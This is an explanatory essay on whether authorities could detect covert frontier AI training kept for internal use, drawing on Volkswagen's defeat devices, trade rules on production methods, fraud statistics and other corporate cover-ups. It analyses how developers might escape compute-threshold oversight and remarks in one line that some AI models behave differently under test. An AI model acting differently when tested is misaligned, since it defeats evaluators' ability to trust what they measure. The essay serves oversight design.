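# Concealed products and concealed production: what corporate cover-ups suggest about detecting covert AI training

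## What is the difference between hiding a product and hiding production?

A company that secretly breaks a rule can hide the violation in what it sells or in how it makes something. A car that pollutes more than the law allows is a concealed product. The violation is in the car itself, so anyone who rents one can measure the exhaust. A plant that secretly makes a forbidden substance is an example of concealed production. The violation is the act of making the substance, which outsiders may never obtain.

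The distinction matters for AI governance. Several groups have proposed laws or treaties that would forbid training very large AI models, or allow it only under licence. A developer could try to evade such a rule by training a model without telling the authority and then using it only in-house. Past corporate cover-ups offer a rough guide to whether anyone would notice, but only if the causes of their failure would also apply to covert training.

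### What training is and how rules measure it

A large AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives their number as hundreds of billions to trillions. During training, software sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network huge amounts of data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers usually begin with pre-training on large general datasets, then adapt the model to particular tasks in post-training.

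Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this step inference, in which the model applies what it learned in training to turn an input into an output. The activity that matters here is frontier training, which uses about as much computing as was used to train the most capable models of the day.

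The proposed rules mostly measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into it. The unit is FLOP, for floating-point operations. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar, is the speed of a chip. The two relate like kilometres and kilometres per hour.) For language models there is a standard estimate:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

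Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the software works backwards to find out how the parameter should change. The true factor varies with the design of the model. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions of AI training, gives a range of 5 to 8 and uses 6. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the same formula and describes the result as a theoretical count, not a measurement of how long the chips ran. A developer's figure for its training compute can therefore be a calculation from N and D, which the developer knows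 but outsiders often do not.

The formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. Scher and colleagues cite similar estimates for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), which they describe as near the frontier in 2025.

An H100-equivalent, a unit of hardware speed, is the quantity of AI chips that computes as fast as one Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues set that speed at 990 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. A single H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so developers run thousands of chips at once.

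Proposed legal limits on the size of training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which name a threshold. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues put the ban at 10^25. Miotti and colleagues put it at 10^27, as does Aguirre, and both proposals would require a licence from 10^25. The example run above would use six times the compute allowed under the strictest ban, but would not need a licence under the two most permissive proposals.

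Part of the spread comes from uncertainty about what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows, and they choose a low limit for that reason. If the frontier has advanced by the time the rule takes effect, a limit that low will also catch training runs well short of it. Under their draft, a run's total is the number of operations in the developer's chosen number format or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by changing the format.

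*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes models which do sensitive work inside the company and are also on sale outside. The wider definition makes sense for deciding what companies should disclose, but the narrow one is more useful for the question of exposure, because outsiders can test a model that is also on sale.

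### The argument in steps

Covert training is frontier training that a developer hides from an authority which forbids it or requires the developer to declare it. The case for thinking that covert training would be unusually hard to catch goes like this:

1. Outsiders exposed many corporate concealments by examining the product. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the familiar example, and Bruce Schneier, in *Volkswagen and Cheating Software*, credits researchers outside the regulator with the discovery.
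2. To do this, an outsider has to get hold of the product, whether by buying it, renting it or, for an AI service, sending it questions.
3. A developer that never sells or releases a model gives outsiders nothing to get hold of.
4. Covert training followed by purely internal deployment therefore escapes the product channel, which is detection by an outsider who obtains the product and tests it.
5. Anyone who wants to detect such training must rely on something else.

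Steps 2 and 3 are close to true by definition. Step 1 is a vague historical claim, since "many" could mean most concealments or a conspicuous few. If products exposed only a small share of them, losing the product as a source of evidence would hinder the authorities less than the Volkswagen case suggests. Step 4 rules out only that source and leaves open whether employees, suppliers or electricity bills would reveal hidden production.

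*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) makes the closest published argument to this one. It says that when a company puts an AI system on the market, outsiders learn about it from the market entry itself, user reports, researchers' analyses, the press, and competitors who look closely. When a system stays inside the company, outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. The paper traces this problem to assumptions that AI rules inherited from the regulation of ordinary products, above all that risks arise from external use and that duties begin when a product enters the market.

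However, they mostly discuss systems that companies may lawfully run while regulators know too little about them. A developer hiding from a prohibition has stronger reasons to keep quiet. They also argue from the wording of laws and companies' incentives, without counting how past concealments came out. Their paper supports steps 3 and 4 but does not change the case for step 1.

### Reach and readability

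The argument confuses whether the output reaches outsiders with whether outsiders who had it could establish the violation by examining it alone. A violation is readable if it can be established from the output alone. In the Volkswagen case, the output reached outsiders and the violation was readable, which makes it easy to overlook that either condition can be missing.

| | Violation readable from the output | Violation not readable from the output |
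|---|---|---|
| **Output reaches outsiders** | Volkswagen's diesel cars | Fish caught with driftnets |
| **Output does not reach outsiders** | CFC-11 made in breach of the ban | Covert training for internal deployment (provisionally) |

Anyone can buy the fish, but nothing about a fish on a counter tells the buyer which kind of net caught it. CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that some factories went on making after a worldwide ban, is the reverse: a freshly made sample would have given the game away, had it come into the hands of someone who wanted to test it. (The boxes are idealised. Some goods reach a few people and not others, and some tests settle a matter only halfway.)

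Covert training sits at the bottom right because a compute threshold limits how much arithmetic went into the model, and a file of weights does not record that amount. Someone with the file can count the parameters, N, but the file does not contain the number of tokens, D, so they cannot complete the formula from the file alone. The placement is provisional because there may be indirect evidence, for example in how capable the model is.

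Whether examining a product reveals a violation depends as much on the wording of the rule as on the product. Suppose a law banned models that comply with any request. Kwon and Casper report that companies use such "helpful-only" versions internally for research. Anyone allowed to type a few questions into one could establish a violation within minutes. If the law instead set a compute threshold, questioning the same model might reveal very little about whether the law had been broken.

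The distinction matters because the two gaps call for different remedies. If only reach is missing, giving an inspector the right to demand a copy of the model, or access to it, restores roughly what the car market provided in Volkswagen's case. If readability is missing, a copy of the model is not enough, and someone has to watch the training or reconstruct it from records. In that case, selling the model would not have exposed the developer either, at least not through testing alone. Step 4 of the argument would still be true, but the decision not to sell would no longer explain why the violation is hard to catch.

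### The same distinction in trade law

Trade lawyers have dealt for decades with violations that can't be detected from the product itself. They distinguish standards for products from rules on "processes and production methods" (PPMs). The OECD's *Processes and Production Methods (PPMs)* (1997) defines these as the ways producers manufacture or process goods and extract or harvest natural resources. It separates product-related methods, which change the product so that harm may appear when someone consumes it, from non-product-related methods, which do harm during production and have no discernible effect on the product's characteristics.

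*Reconciling trade measures with development and sustainability concerns* (Holzer, 2023) gives the alternative names "incorporated" and "unincorporated", which are easier to remember. A limit on pesticide residues in vegetables regulates an incorporated method, since a laboratory can test the vegetables for residues. A welfare standard for laying hens regulates an unincorporated method, since the eggs look the same however the hens are kept. A cap on training compute also appears to regulate an unincorporated method.

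A country that wants to enforce an unincorporated rule against imports faces two difficulties. The first is legal. World trade law requires equal treatment of "like" products, and in the early 1990s a panel ruling on American restrictions on tuna from Mexico held that a difference in production method does not justify different treatment if it leaves the product unchanged. According to Holzer, the doctrine softened after the Shrimp/Turtle dispute later that decade. A measure based on production methods may still break the basic rules, but a country can defend it under the general exceptions for environmental and similar aims. The debate continues, and IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, treats the complaints by Indonesia and Malaysia against the EU's biofuel rules for palm oil as part of it.

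The other difficulty is practical, and changing the doctrine would not remove it. According to the OECD, the technology of the time could not detect most production methods in the product itself. A customs officer could not tell whether newsprint contained recycled fibre, whether timber came from a sustainably managed forest, or whether an article had been made with ozone-depleting substances it no longer contained. In most cases only on-site inspection, monitoring and certification in the exporting country would work. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting substances, provided for trade measures against goods made with them, but its parties did not implement those measures because they did not consider it feasible to identify the goods. Even for incorporated methods, the OECD found cases in which inspecting the product was difficult or required very sophisticated tests,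 and suggested a certificate from the exporting country instead. Readability therefore depends partly on how good the tests are, and a violation can become readable when they improve.

The parallel with covert training fails in one respect, which favours the developer. An exporter wants to enter the market, so the importing country can require a certificate for entry, which gives it leverage over a factory it could not otherwise inspect. A developer that never offers its model to anyone doesn't need to bring a product across a border or apply for approval, so the authority has no opportunity to require documents unless it finds one at an earlier stage.

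### Why train a model and never sell it?

Training at this scale is expensive, and sales are the obvious way to earn the money back. Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, see a competing motive to keep a model inside the company. A sufficiently capable model could do the work of AI researchers, who are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff. The first company to build such a model could use it to build a better one and pull further ahead, and would have good reason to show its rivals as little as possible. Stix and colleagues think it likely that a growing number of systems will be used only internally, possibly for as long as they are in use. Kwon and Casper add that some uses may be too strategically important, or too risky, to expose to outsiders.

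A prohibition would supply one more motive, since offering the model to the public would at least invite questions about where it came from.

It is harder to say how much of this has happened. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". This is evidence of heavy internal use before release, but only weak evidence of permanent withholding, because Anthropic published benchmark results for the model while it was still unreleased. If a company trained a model, kept it internal permanently and told nobody, there would be no such statements to find, so the absence of known cases is little evidence either way.

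## How did road tests expose Volkswagen?

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the American emissions test in the laboratory but exceeded the limit on the road. A small university team measured the difference with instruments carried in the cars. The measurements raised a suspicion but did not prove it. The authorities accused the company only after another 16 months of questions, retests and false explanations, and by then one of its employees had revealed the secret.

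### How the cars recognised a test

The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and respiratory illness. To sell a new car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and California requires a separate approval from its Air Resources Board (CARB). To get them, the manufacturer submits results from a standard test. A technician puts the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still, and drives it through a fixed sequence of speeds for about 31 minutes. Volkswagen's diesels had to emit less than 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

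Regulators publish the sequence so that any laboratory can repeat the test. As Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It*, publication also lets a manufacturer program a car to recognise it. At every moment of the test the car should have covered a known distance, and an ordinary journey soon departs from that pattern. Software that exploits this is a defeat device: it makes the product behave lawfully when someone tests it and otherwise when someone uses it. (Some AI models also behave differently under test.)

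The legal definition of a defeat device is narrower. *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) describes the American version as a control that makes the emissions system less effective in conditions drivers can expect to meet in normal use, with exceptions, for instance where the control protects the engine from damage. A car that pollutes more on the road than in the laboratory therefore does not necessarily contain a defeat device, so Volkswagen could offer innocent explanations for the difference.

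The statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Justice Department is the fullest account of what the company did, and it carries more weight than an indictment because Volkswagen accepted it in pleading guilty. In 2006 the company's engineers were designing a 2.0-litre diesel for the American market. Their supervisors realised that the car could not meet the stricter emissions limits due in 2007 and still attract enough buyers, so they had the engineers write software that recognised the standard test cycles, an idea borrowed from Audi. The car ran in a mode that met the limits during tests, but its emissions controls did far less the rest of the time. Some engineers objected, and in November 2006 a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

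According to Muncrief and colleagues, the EPA later listed the software's inputs as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Volkswagen added the steering wheel check after parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012. Its engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. Nobody turns the steering wheel on a dynamometer, so its angle helps distinguish a test from ordinary driving. Volkswagen activated the check in 2013 and later added it to cars already on the road during maintenance, while telling regulators and customers that the update improved the cars. In September 2013, according to PBS's *Volkswagen engineer pleads guilty to conspiracy in emissions scandal*, an employee preparing a car for a test wrote that if it went well, the function was "probably truly watertight", although the university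 team had finished its road tests four months earlier.

### Three cars on California roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit that supplies research to regulators, commissioned those tests hoping to persuade European legislators that diesels could be clean. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that European diesels emitted, on average, four to seven times their NOx limits on the road, and the ICCT wanted to test similar cars sold in America, where the limits were stricter. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that their laboratory at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $193,662, with several options, and received about $69,387.

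The team described the work in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). They rented two cars from agencies and got the third from a private owner. They checked all three for fault codes and found none. The report called the cars Vehicles A, B and C. *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* (Thiruvengadam, 2019) identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

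Each car carried a portable emissions measurement system, which analyses the exhaust continuously as the car drives. The five routes were a highway run in Los Angeles, city driving in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a climb of about 1,000 metres to Mount Baldy and back. The Los Angeles city route largely followed the streets that regulators had used to develop the laboratory cycle. The Jetta and the Passat also went through the standard dynamometer test at CARB's laboratory.

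| Car | NOx control | CARB's laboratory | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Trap that stores NOx | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea injected into the exhaust | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Urea injected into the exhaust | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route |

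The team also drove the Passat about 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but it complied on flat stretches under cruise control. A shorter or gentler road test might have missed the problem in that car.

It is hard to put these results down to experimental error. The Jetta and the Passat had passed in the regulator's laboratory on fuel from the same batch they burned on the road. The team started the road tests with warm engines, although it is cold starts that usually produce extra NOx. The equipment and crew added about 300 kilograms to each Volkswagen, but they added over 500 to the BMW, which still met the limit on four routes out of five. The BMW mattered for another reason too. Without it, Volkswagen could have argued that no diesel met the American standard in real driving. (It was one car, with a bigger engine, so it could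 only show that compliance was possible.)

None of this proved fraud. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. Bruce Schneier credits outside researchers with the discovery, but Thiruvengadam says the team "did not find any defeat devices" and could not have identified one from a sample of three. Some of those involved did suspect one. John German of the ICCT told MPR News, in *How a little lab in West Virginia caught Volkswagen's big cheat*, that he thought of a defeat device at once, but that nobody makes such an accusation without being sure. The ICCT gave the data to the EPA and CARB.

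### From the report to the accusation

Volkswagen knew the results by March 2014, two months before the report came out. According to the Justice Department's statement of facts, engineers formed a task force to prepare answers for the regulators, and in April its members briefed a supervisor on the fines the company might face. The law allowed up to $37,500 per vehicle, or more than $18 billion for half a million cars. The company's head of environmental compliance in America wrote in an internal email, which Thiruvengadam reproduces, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." Supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate.

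CARB, working with the EPA, asked increasingly specific questions and ran its own tests. In October 2014 Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the discrepancy. In December the company notified the regulators of a voluntary recall. The indictment, as summarised in The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016), alleges that the recall was fraudulent because it left the defeat device in place. A fake repair can delay exposure by months, because the regulator has to let the company carry it out before anyone can show that it failed.

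The regulators' main leverage over Volkswagen was that it still needed their approval for its next models, but they did not always use it well. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 models with Audi's 3.0-litre engine until Audi confirmed that they were free of the problem. On 24 March Audi employees falsely told CARB that they were, and CARB approved the cars the next day without independently verifying the claim.

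The same threat worked better against the 2.0-litre cars. When regulators said they might not certify the 2016 models, Volkswagen's supervisors asked for a briefing and received it on 27 July. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Pleads Guilty*, Oliver Schmidt, who wrote the email about honesty, admitted that management then told him to get CARB's approval for more cars without disclosing the cheat. On 18 August supervisors approved a script for a meeting with CARB the next day. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and told the officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. A supervisor formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA issued its public notice of violation on 18 September.

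Accounts differ on who uncovered the software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* says that the agencies did, after the university's work raised questions. In the Justice Department's chronology, the employee's disclosure comes before any official finding. Both accounts can be right, because the retests and increasingly narrow questions had probably ruled out most innocent explanations by the time the employee disclosed the real one.

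CARB might well have found the cheating on its own eventually. On 2 November the EPA issued a second notice, for the 3.0-litre engines, and according to the statement of facts the agency had discovered this violation itself. Volkswagen denied the charge the same day, but Audi admitted it on 19 November. By then the EPA had told manufacturers that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its tests, as Vehicle Service Pros reported in *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). The 3.0-litre software used a timer that ran for about as long as the laboratory test, according to Muncrief and colleagues. The regulators had been suspicious of these engines since January, but the second accusation came about six weeks after the first case had shown them what to look for.

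Delay also gave Volkswagen time to destroy evidence. As it prepared to confess, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. But they could not destroy the cars, because American customers already had more than half a million of them with the software installed.

### Trucks before, firmware after

Defeat devices were an old problem. Carder and colleagues note that the EPA had sued Volkswagen in 1974 over devices in its 1973 models, a case the company settled for $120,000. A larger case followed in 1998, when seven makers of heavy diesel truck engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, agreed to spend more than a billion dollars to settle charges that their engines contained defeat devices. The Justice Department called it the largest enforcement action in the history of the Clean Air Act. According to DieselNet,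 during highway driving, which the certification test did not reproduce, the control software switched to a mode that saved fuel but produced more NOx. As many as 1.3 million trucks were involved. The manufacturers denied breaking the law. Their defence appears in the title of a Transport Topics report, *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*.

The truck settlement helped to expose Volkswagen 17 years later by paying for much of the expertise behind the road tests. Kappanna, a member of the team that tested the Volkswagens, traces the emissions standards for trucks in use to that settlement in *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software* (2015). Another member, Daniel Carder, had belonged to a West Virginia group that pioneered portable testing as part of the settlement, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to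 Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA*. But American rules still did not require road tests of passenger vehicles when the team tested the Jetta and the Passat.

After the scandal, Contag and colleagues developed a way to look for the cheating without road tests. They wrote a program that searches firmware, the software stored in a car's engine control unit, for Volkswagen's test-recognition code. In 926 firmware images, it found 406 potential defeat devices, covering eight years and more than a dozen models. The count shows how widely the code had spread, but it is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could have discovered the code, since the researchers already knew what to look for.

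Their other finding is better evidence on that point. They identified a defeat device in the Fiat 500X that, as far as they knew, nobody had publicly described. It cut back the emissions controls after 26 minutes and 40 seconds, roughly the length of many official tests. They found it without a confession to guide them, although road tests had already prompted an investigation of Fiat Chrysler in Europe. They also used technical documents explaining the software, written by Bosch, which made the control units for both companies, and traded online by enthusiasts who modify engines. With both the firmware and the documents, an outsider could see the violation itself, while exhaust tests had shown only its effect on emissions.

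### The five conditions

Five things had to come together for the product channel to work against Volkswagen:

1. Outsiders could get the product. The team rented or borrowed its cars and did not need Volkswagen's consent.
2. A public standard named a quantity that anyone with the right equipment could measure. Without the figure of 0.07 grams per mile, the road results would have been a curiosity.
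3. An independent instrument existed. The team could compare its readings with those of CARB's laboratory, so Volkswagen could not easily dismiss them.
4. The regulator had leverage. It could impose large fines and, more urgently for the company, keep next year's cars off the market.
5. An insider turned suspicion into proof.

The second condition is less strict than it seems. The standard applied to the laboratory test, which the cars passed, and no rule limited NOx emissions from passenger cars on the open road. The law did forbid the defeat device. High emissions on the road were a clue that the cars might contain one, and the authorities then had to trace the emissions to their cause. Volkswagen's violation could eventually be identified, as the firmware studies confirm, but the exhaust measurements alone did not establish it.

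Europe provides a rough test of the fourth condition. Volkswagen sold more than 8 million of the affected cars there, compared with about half a million in the United States. Researchers had owned portable instruments for years and had published findings of high road emissions by 2011. European authorities received the same information as the Americans and did not investigate, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*. The legal definition of a defeat device was almost identical, but Muncrief and colleagues show that enforcement differed. American law made manufacturers declare and justify every such control when they applied for approval, while European law had no comparable procedure and left penalties to the member states. The comparison is imperfect, because many European diesels had high road emissions and no single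 maker stood out. Even so, it suggests that measurements achieve little when no authority is willing and able to act on them.

The fifth condition, help from an insider, seems the least strict. An insider ended the 2.0-litre case, but the second notice and the Fiat finding apparently didn't need one. A safer claim is that somebody had to explain the measurement, and that an employee can explain it much faster than an outside investigator can. Whistleblower rewards are meant to make such help more likely.

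### How far did chance matter?

Thiruvengadam writes that serendipity "played a major role". The sponsor wanted good news about diesels, and the researchers hoped for a few journal papers. They had planned to test around Morgantown in West Virginia and in northern Florida, and went to California only because they could find cars there. This gave them access to CARB's laboratory, where the same cars passed, which made the road results so striking. The ICCT had asked for one car with a NOx trap and two with urea injection. If all three had been BMWs, the study might have reported that clean diesels worked.

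The cars had been on sale since model year 2009, four years before this team took two of them on the road and more than six before the notice of violation. Throughout that time, the cars kept passing the official tests because those tests used the cycle that the software recognised.

But somebody else would probably have found the discrepancy eventually. Portable instruments were becoming more common, the European results had given researchers a reason to look, and by October 2014 the ICCT had analysed the road emissions of 15 diesel cars. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there was a one-in-five chance of a competent outsider testing a Volkswagen on American roads. The chance of going untested for n years would then be 0.8^n, or 41% after four years and 11% after ten. A manufacturer that sells a durable product has to avoid detection every year, while testers' instruments improve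 and the old products remain available for inspection.

Chance therefore seems to have determined when the discrepancy came out and who found it, more than whether it came out at all. The timing still matters a great deal for AI. Regulators could fine Volkswagen for cars it had sold six years earlier, but an authority trying to prevent a dangerous training run gains little from learning about it six years late.

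## How often does the product give a corporate concealment away?

The Volkswagen case proves that examining a product can expose what its maker concealed. The argument about covert training depends on the stronger claim that many corporate concealments were exposed this way, and that those without a product to examine were exposed less often. The statistics offer little support for this. In a leading study of fraud at large American companies, customers and competitors together exposed fewer than one case in twenty. But the study mainly covers what companies told their investors, which no customer could check by examining a product, and it can't include frauds that nobody discovered.

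### Who brings fraud to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed against companies in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept only domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped suits that looked frivolous, such as those a judge dismissed or the company settled for under $3 million. That left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, because companies almost always settle without admitting anything. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to identify who initiated the exposure.

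The study credits whoever started the process of exposing the fraud, who is often not the person the press later celebrated. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, it credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually described as the whistleblower. By the same rule, the road tests would get the credit for Volkswagen, rather than the employee who explained the software.

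In 64 of the 216 cases the company's own management or board disclosed the problem. The other 152 divide as follows:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| News media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other public bodies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
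| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

No row exactly matches the product channel. Clients and competitors come closest, but journalists and industry regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can test products too. Even on the very generous assumption that every case in those three rows began with somebody examining a product, the total would be 47 cases, or 31%. The true figure must be well below that, since the media row includes Enron, which wasn't exposed by examining a product.

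Employees top the table, partly because, according to Dyck and colleagues, they often come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. Money also matters. American law gives people who report fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that they were fired, resigned under pressure or lost much of their responsibility as a result.

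None of this depends on a product being on sale, so it weakens the idea that a company with nothing on the market is safe from detection. But the sample is a poor match for covert training. The offence in these cases is misleading investors, and Enron's customers could not learn about its accounts from the electricity they bought. About a third of the cases, though, also involved another offence that the company had hidden from its shareholders, as when the auction house Sotheby's fixed prices with Christie's. The sample is also limited to companies with traded shares. Short sellers and analysts account for 28% of the 152 cases, and a privately owned AI developer would have no short sellers and few analysts watching it.

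The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has a larger and newer sample. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, nearly three times the share of the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips and customers 21%, so customers' tips uncovered about 9% of all cases. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection.

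Twelve months is encouragingly short, but these frauds are mostly crimes against a company. ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by misusing the employer's resources. The employer is the victim, so it has good reason to set up a hotline and audit its own books. With covert training, the employer is the offender, and the people who would normally receive an internal tip may have ordered the training themselves. In the Volkswagen case, where the company was also the offender, the first affected cars went on sale more than six years before the official accusation.

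### How much is never found

In later work, Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to estimate how much corporate fraud is never discovered. They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies until the Enron scandal destroyed it. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who were anxious to avoid another Enron. Journalists, investors and regulators also examined these companies more closely. The collapse was a natural experiment because it sharply increased scrutiny of one group of companies for reasons unrelated to how honest each company was.

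Comparing that group with everyone else gives an estimate of how much fraud ordinary scrutiny catches:

$$\text{share of fraud normally caught} = \frac{\text{rate of exposed fraud at other companies}}{\text{rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients}}$$

In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck says that former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud as other companies. If, for example, fraud came to light at 6% of those clients and 2% of ordinary companies over the same period, ordinary scrutiny was catching about a third of the fraud.

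The formula assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies and that the new scrutiny caught all of their fraud. Despite the firm's reputation, the economists found no sign of excess fraud among its clients before the collapse, and the two groups looked alike again once the extra scrutiny had faded. The new scrutiny surely missed some fraud, which would mean that ordinary scrutiny catches even less than the formula suggests.

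The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. The share of misconduct caught ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on the definition. Their preferred figure is 33%, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. Some of these estimates rest on few cases (21 under the narrowest definition), but they all imply that about half or more of the misconduct went undiscovered, even though these were listed companies, which have to publish audited accounts.

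In a cartel, competing companies secretly agree on prices. As in the Volkswagen case, customers have the product, and they also know its price. But they can't detect the agreement from either, because prices can rise for many innocent reasons.

Economists and lawyers often say that a cartel has about a 15% chance of being caught in any given year. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, trace the figure to studies of convictions. One estimated 13% to 17% a year from 184 American convictions between 1961 and 1988, and another estimated about 13% from 86 European convictions between 1969 and 2007. Both estimates are based on how long the convicted cartels had lasted. If a cartel has the same chance of ending every year, its average life in years is one divided by that chance, so an average life of seven years implies a chance of about 14%.

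Harrington and Wei point out that this is the chance of the cartel ending, and a cartel can also end because its members fall out. If *k* is the yearly chance of collapse and *q* the yearly chance of being caught while active, then:

$$\text{yearly chance of ending} = 1 - (1-k)(1-q)$$

The lifespans of convicted cartels show only the total rate at which cartels end, whether they collapse or are caught. A total of 15% a year is consistent with the authorities catching 15% and none collapsing, or with the authorities catching 1% and 14% collapsing. The familiar figure is therefore an upper limit on the chance of being caught in a given year. The share of cartels that are never caught could be anything from almost none to almost all, and no number of additional convictions would settle it. Harrington admits to having made the same mistake in earlier work, treating the total as the chance of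 being caught.

### Three products that customers did not see through

The fraud and cartel figures might understate how often products reveal a concealment, since false accounts and secret agreements are not part of the goods sold. But companies have also cheated on the safety or quality of the goods themselves and sold them openly for years without their customers exposing the cheating.

In April 2023, after a whistleblower's report, Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker owned by Toyota, admitted that its engineers had falsified side-collision tests by altering the door linings of the cars they submitted. The cars on sale lacked the alteration. An independent committee then examined the company's other tests and in December reported 174 further irregularities, affecting 64 models, some of them sold under other brands. The oldest dated from 1989, so some form of the practice had lasted 34 years.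 In some tests the engineers had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the sensors that a car on the road would rely on.

An outsider could have bought a Daihatsu and crash-tested it, but that would have been expensive and would probably have revealed nothing, because nearly all the cars met the safety standards when the company and the Japanese transport ministry rechecked them. The violation lay mostly in how Daihatsu had obtained its approvals. The door lining is a partial exception, because it differed between the showroom cars and the test car. Comparing the two would have revealed the difference, but only the company and the testers had both.

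The Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy falsified data about medicines it sold in the United States and elsewhere. Dinesh Thakur, an executive, documented the falsification inside the company in 2004 and reported it to the FDA in 2005. The agency blocked imports of about 30 of the company's drugs in 2008, and in 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges as part of a $500 million settlement. Thakur received more than $48 million of the settlement as a reward. The first public penalty came at least four years after the first internal account, and the guilty plea came almost nine years after it.

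Much of the false data concerned shelf life. A manufacturer is supposed to test stored samples every several months to show that a drug stays effective until its expiry date. Ranbaxy ran some of those tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, and reported false dates. Most of this violation could not be detected from the pills themselves. A chemist could measure how much of the active ingredient a pill contained, but not when the company had tested other pills from the same batch. Bad manufacturing could also have produced weak or contaminated pills, which a laboratory would have detected, but in 2009 the FDA said that it had no evidence that the drugs on the market failed their specifications.

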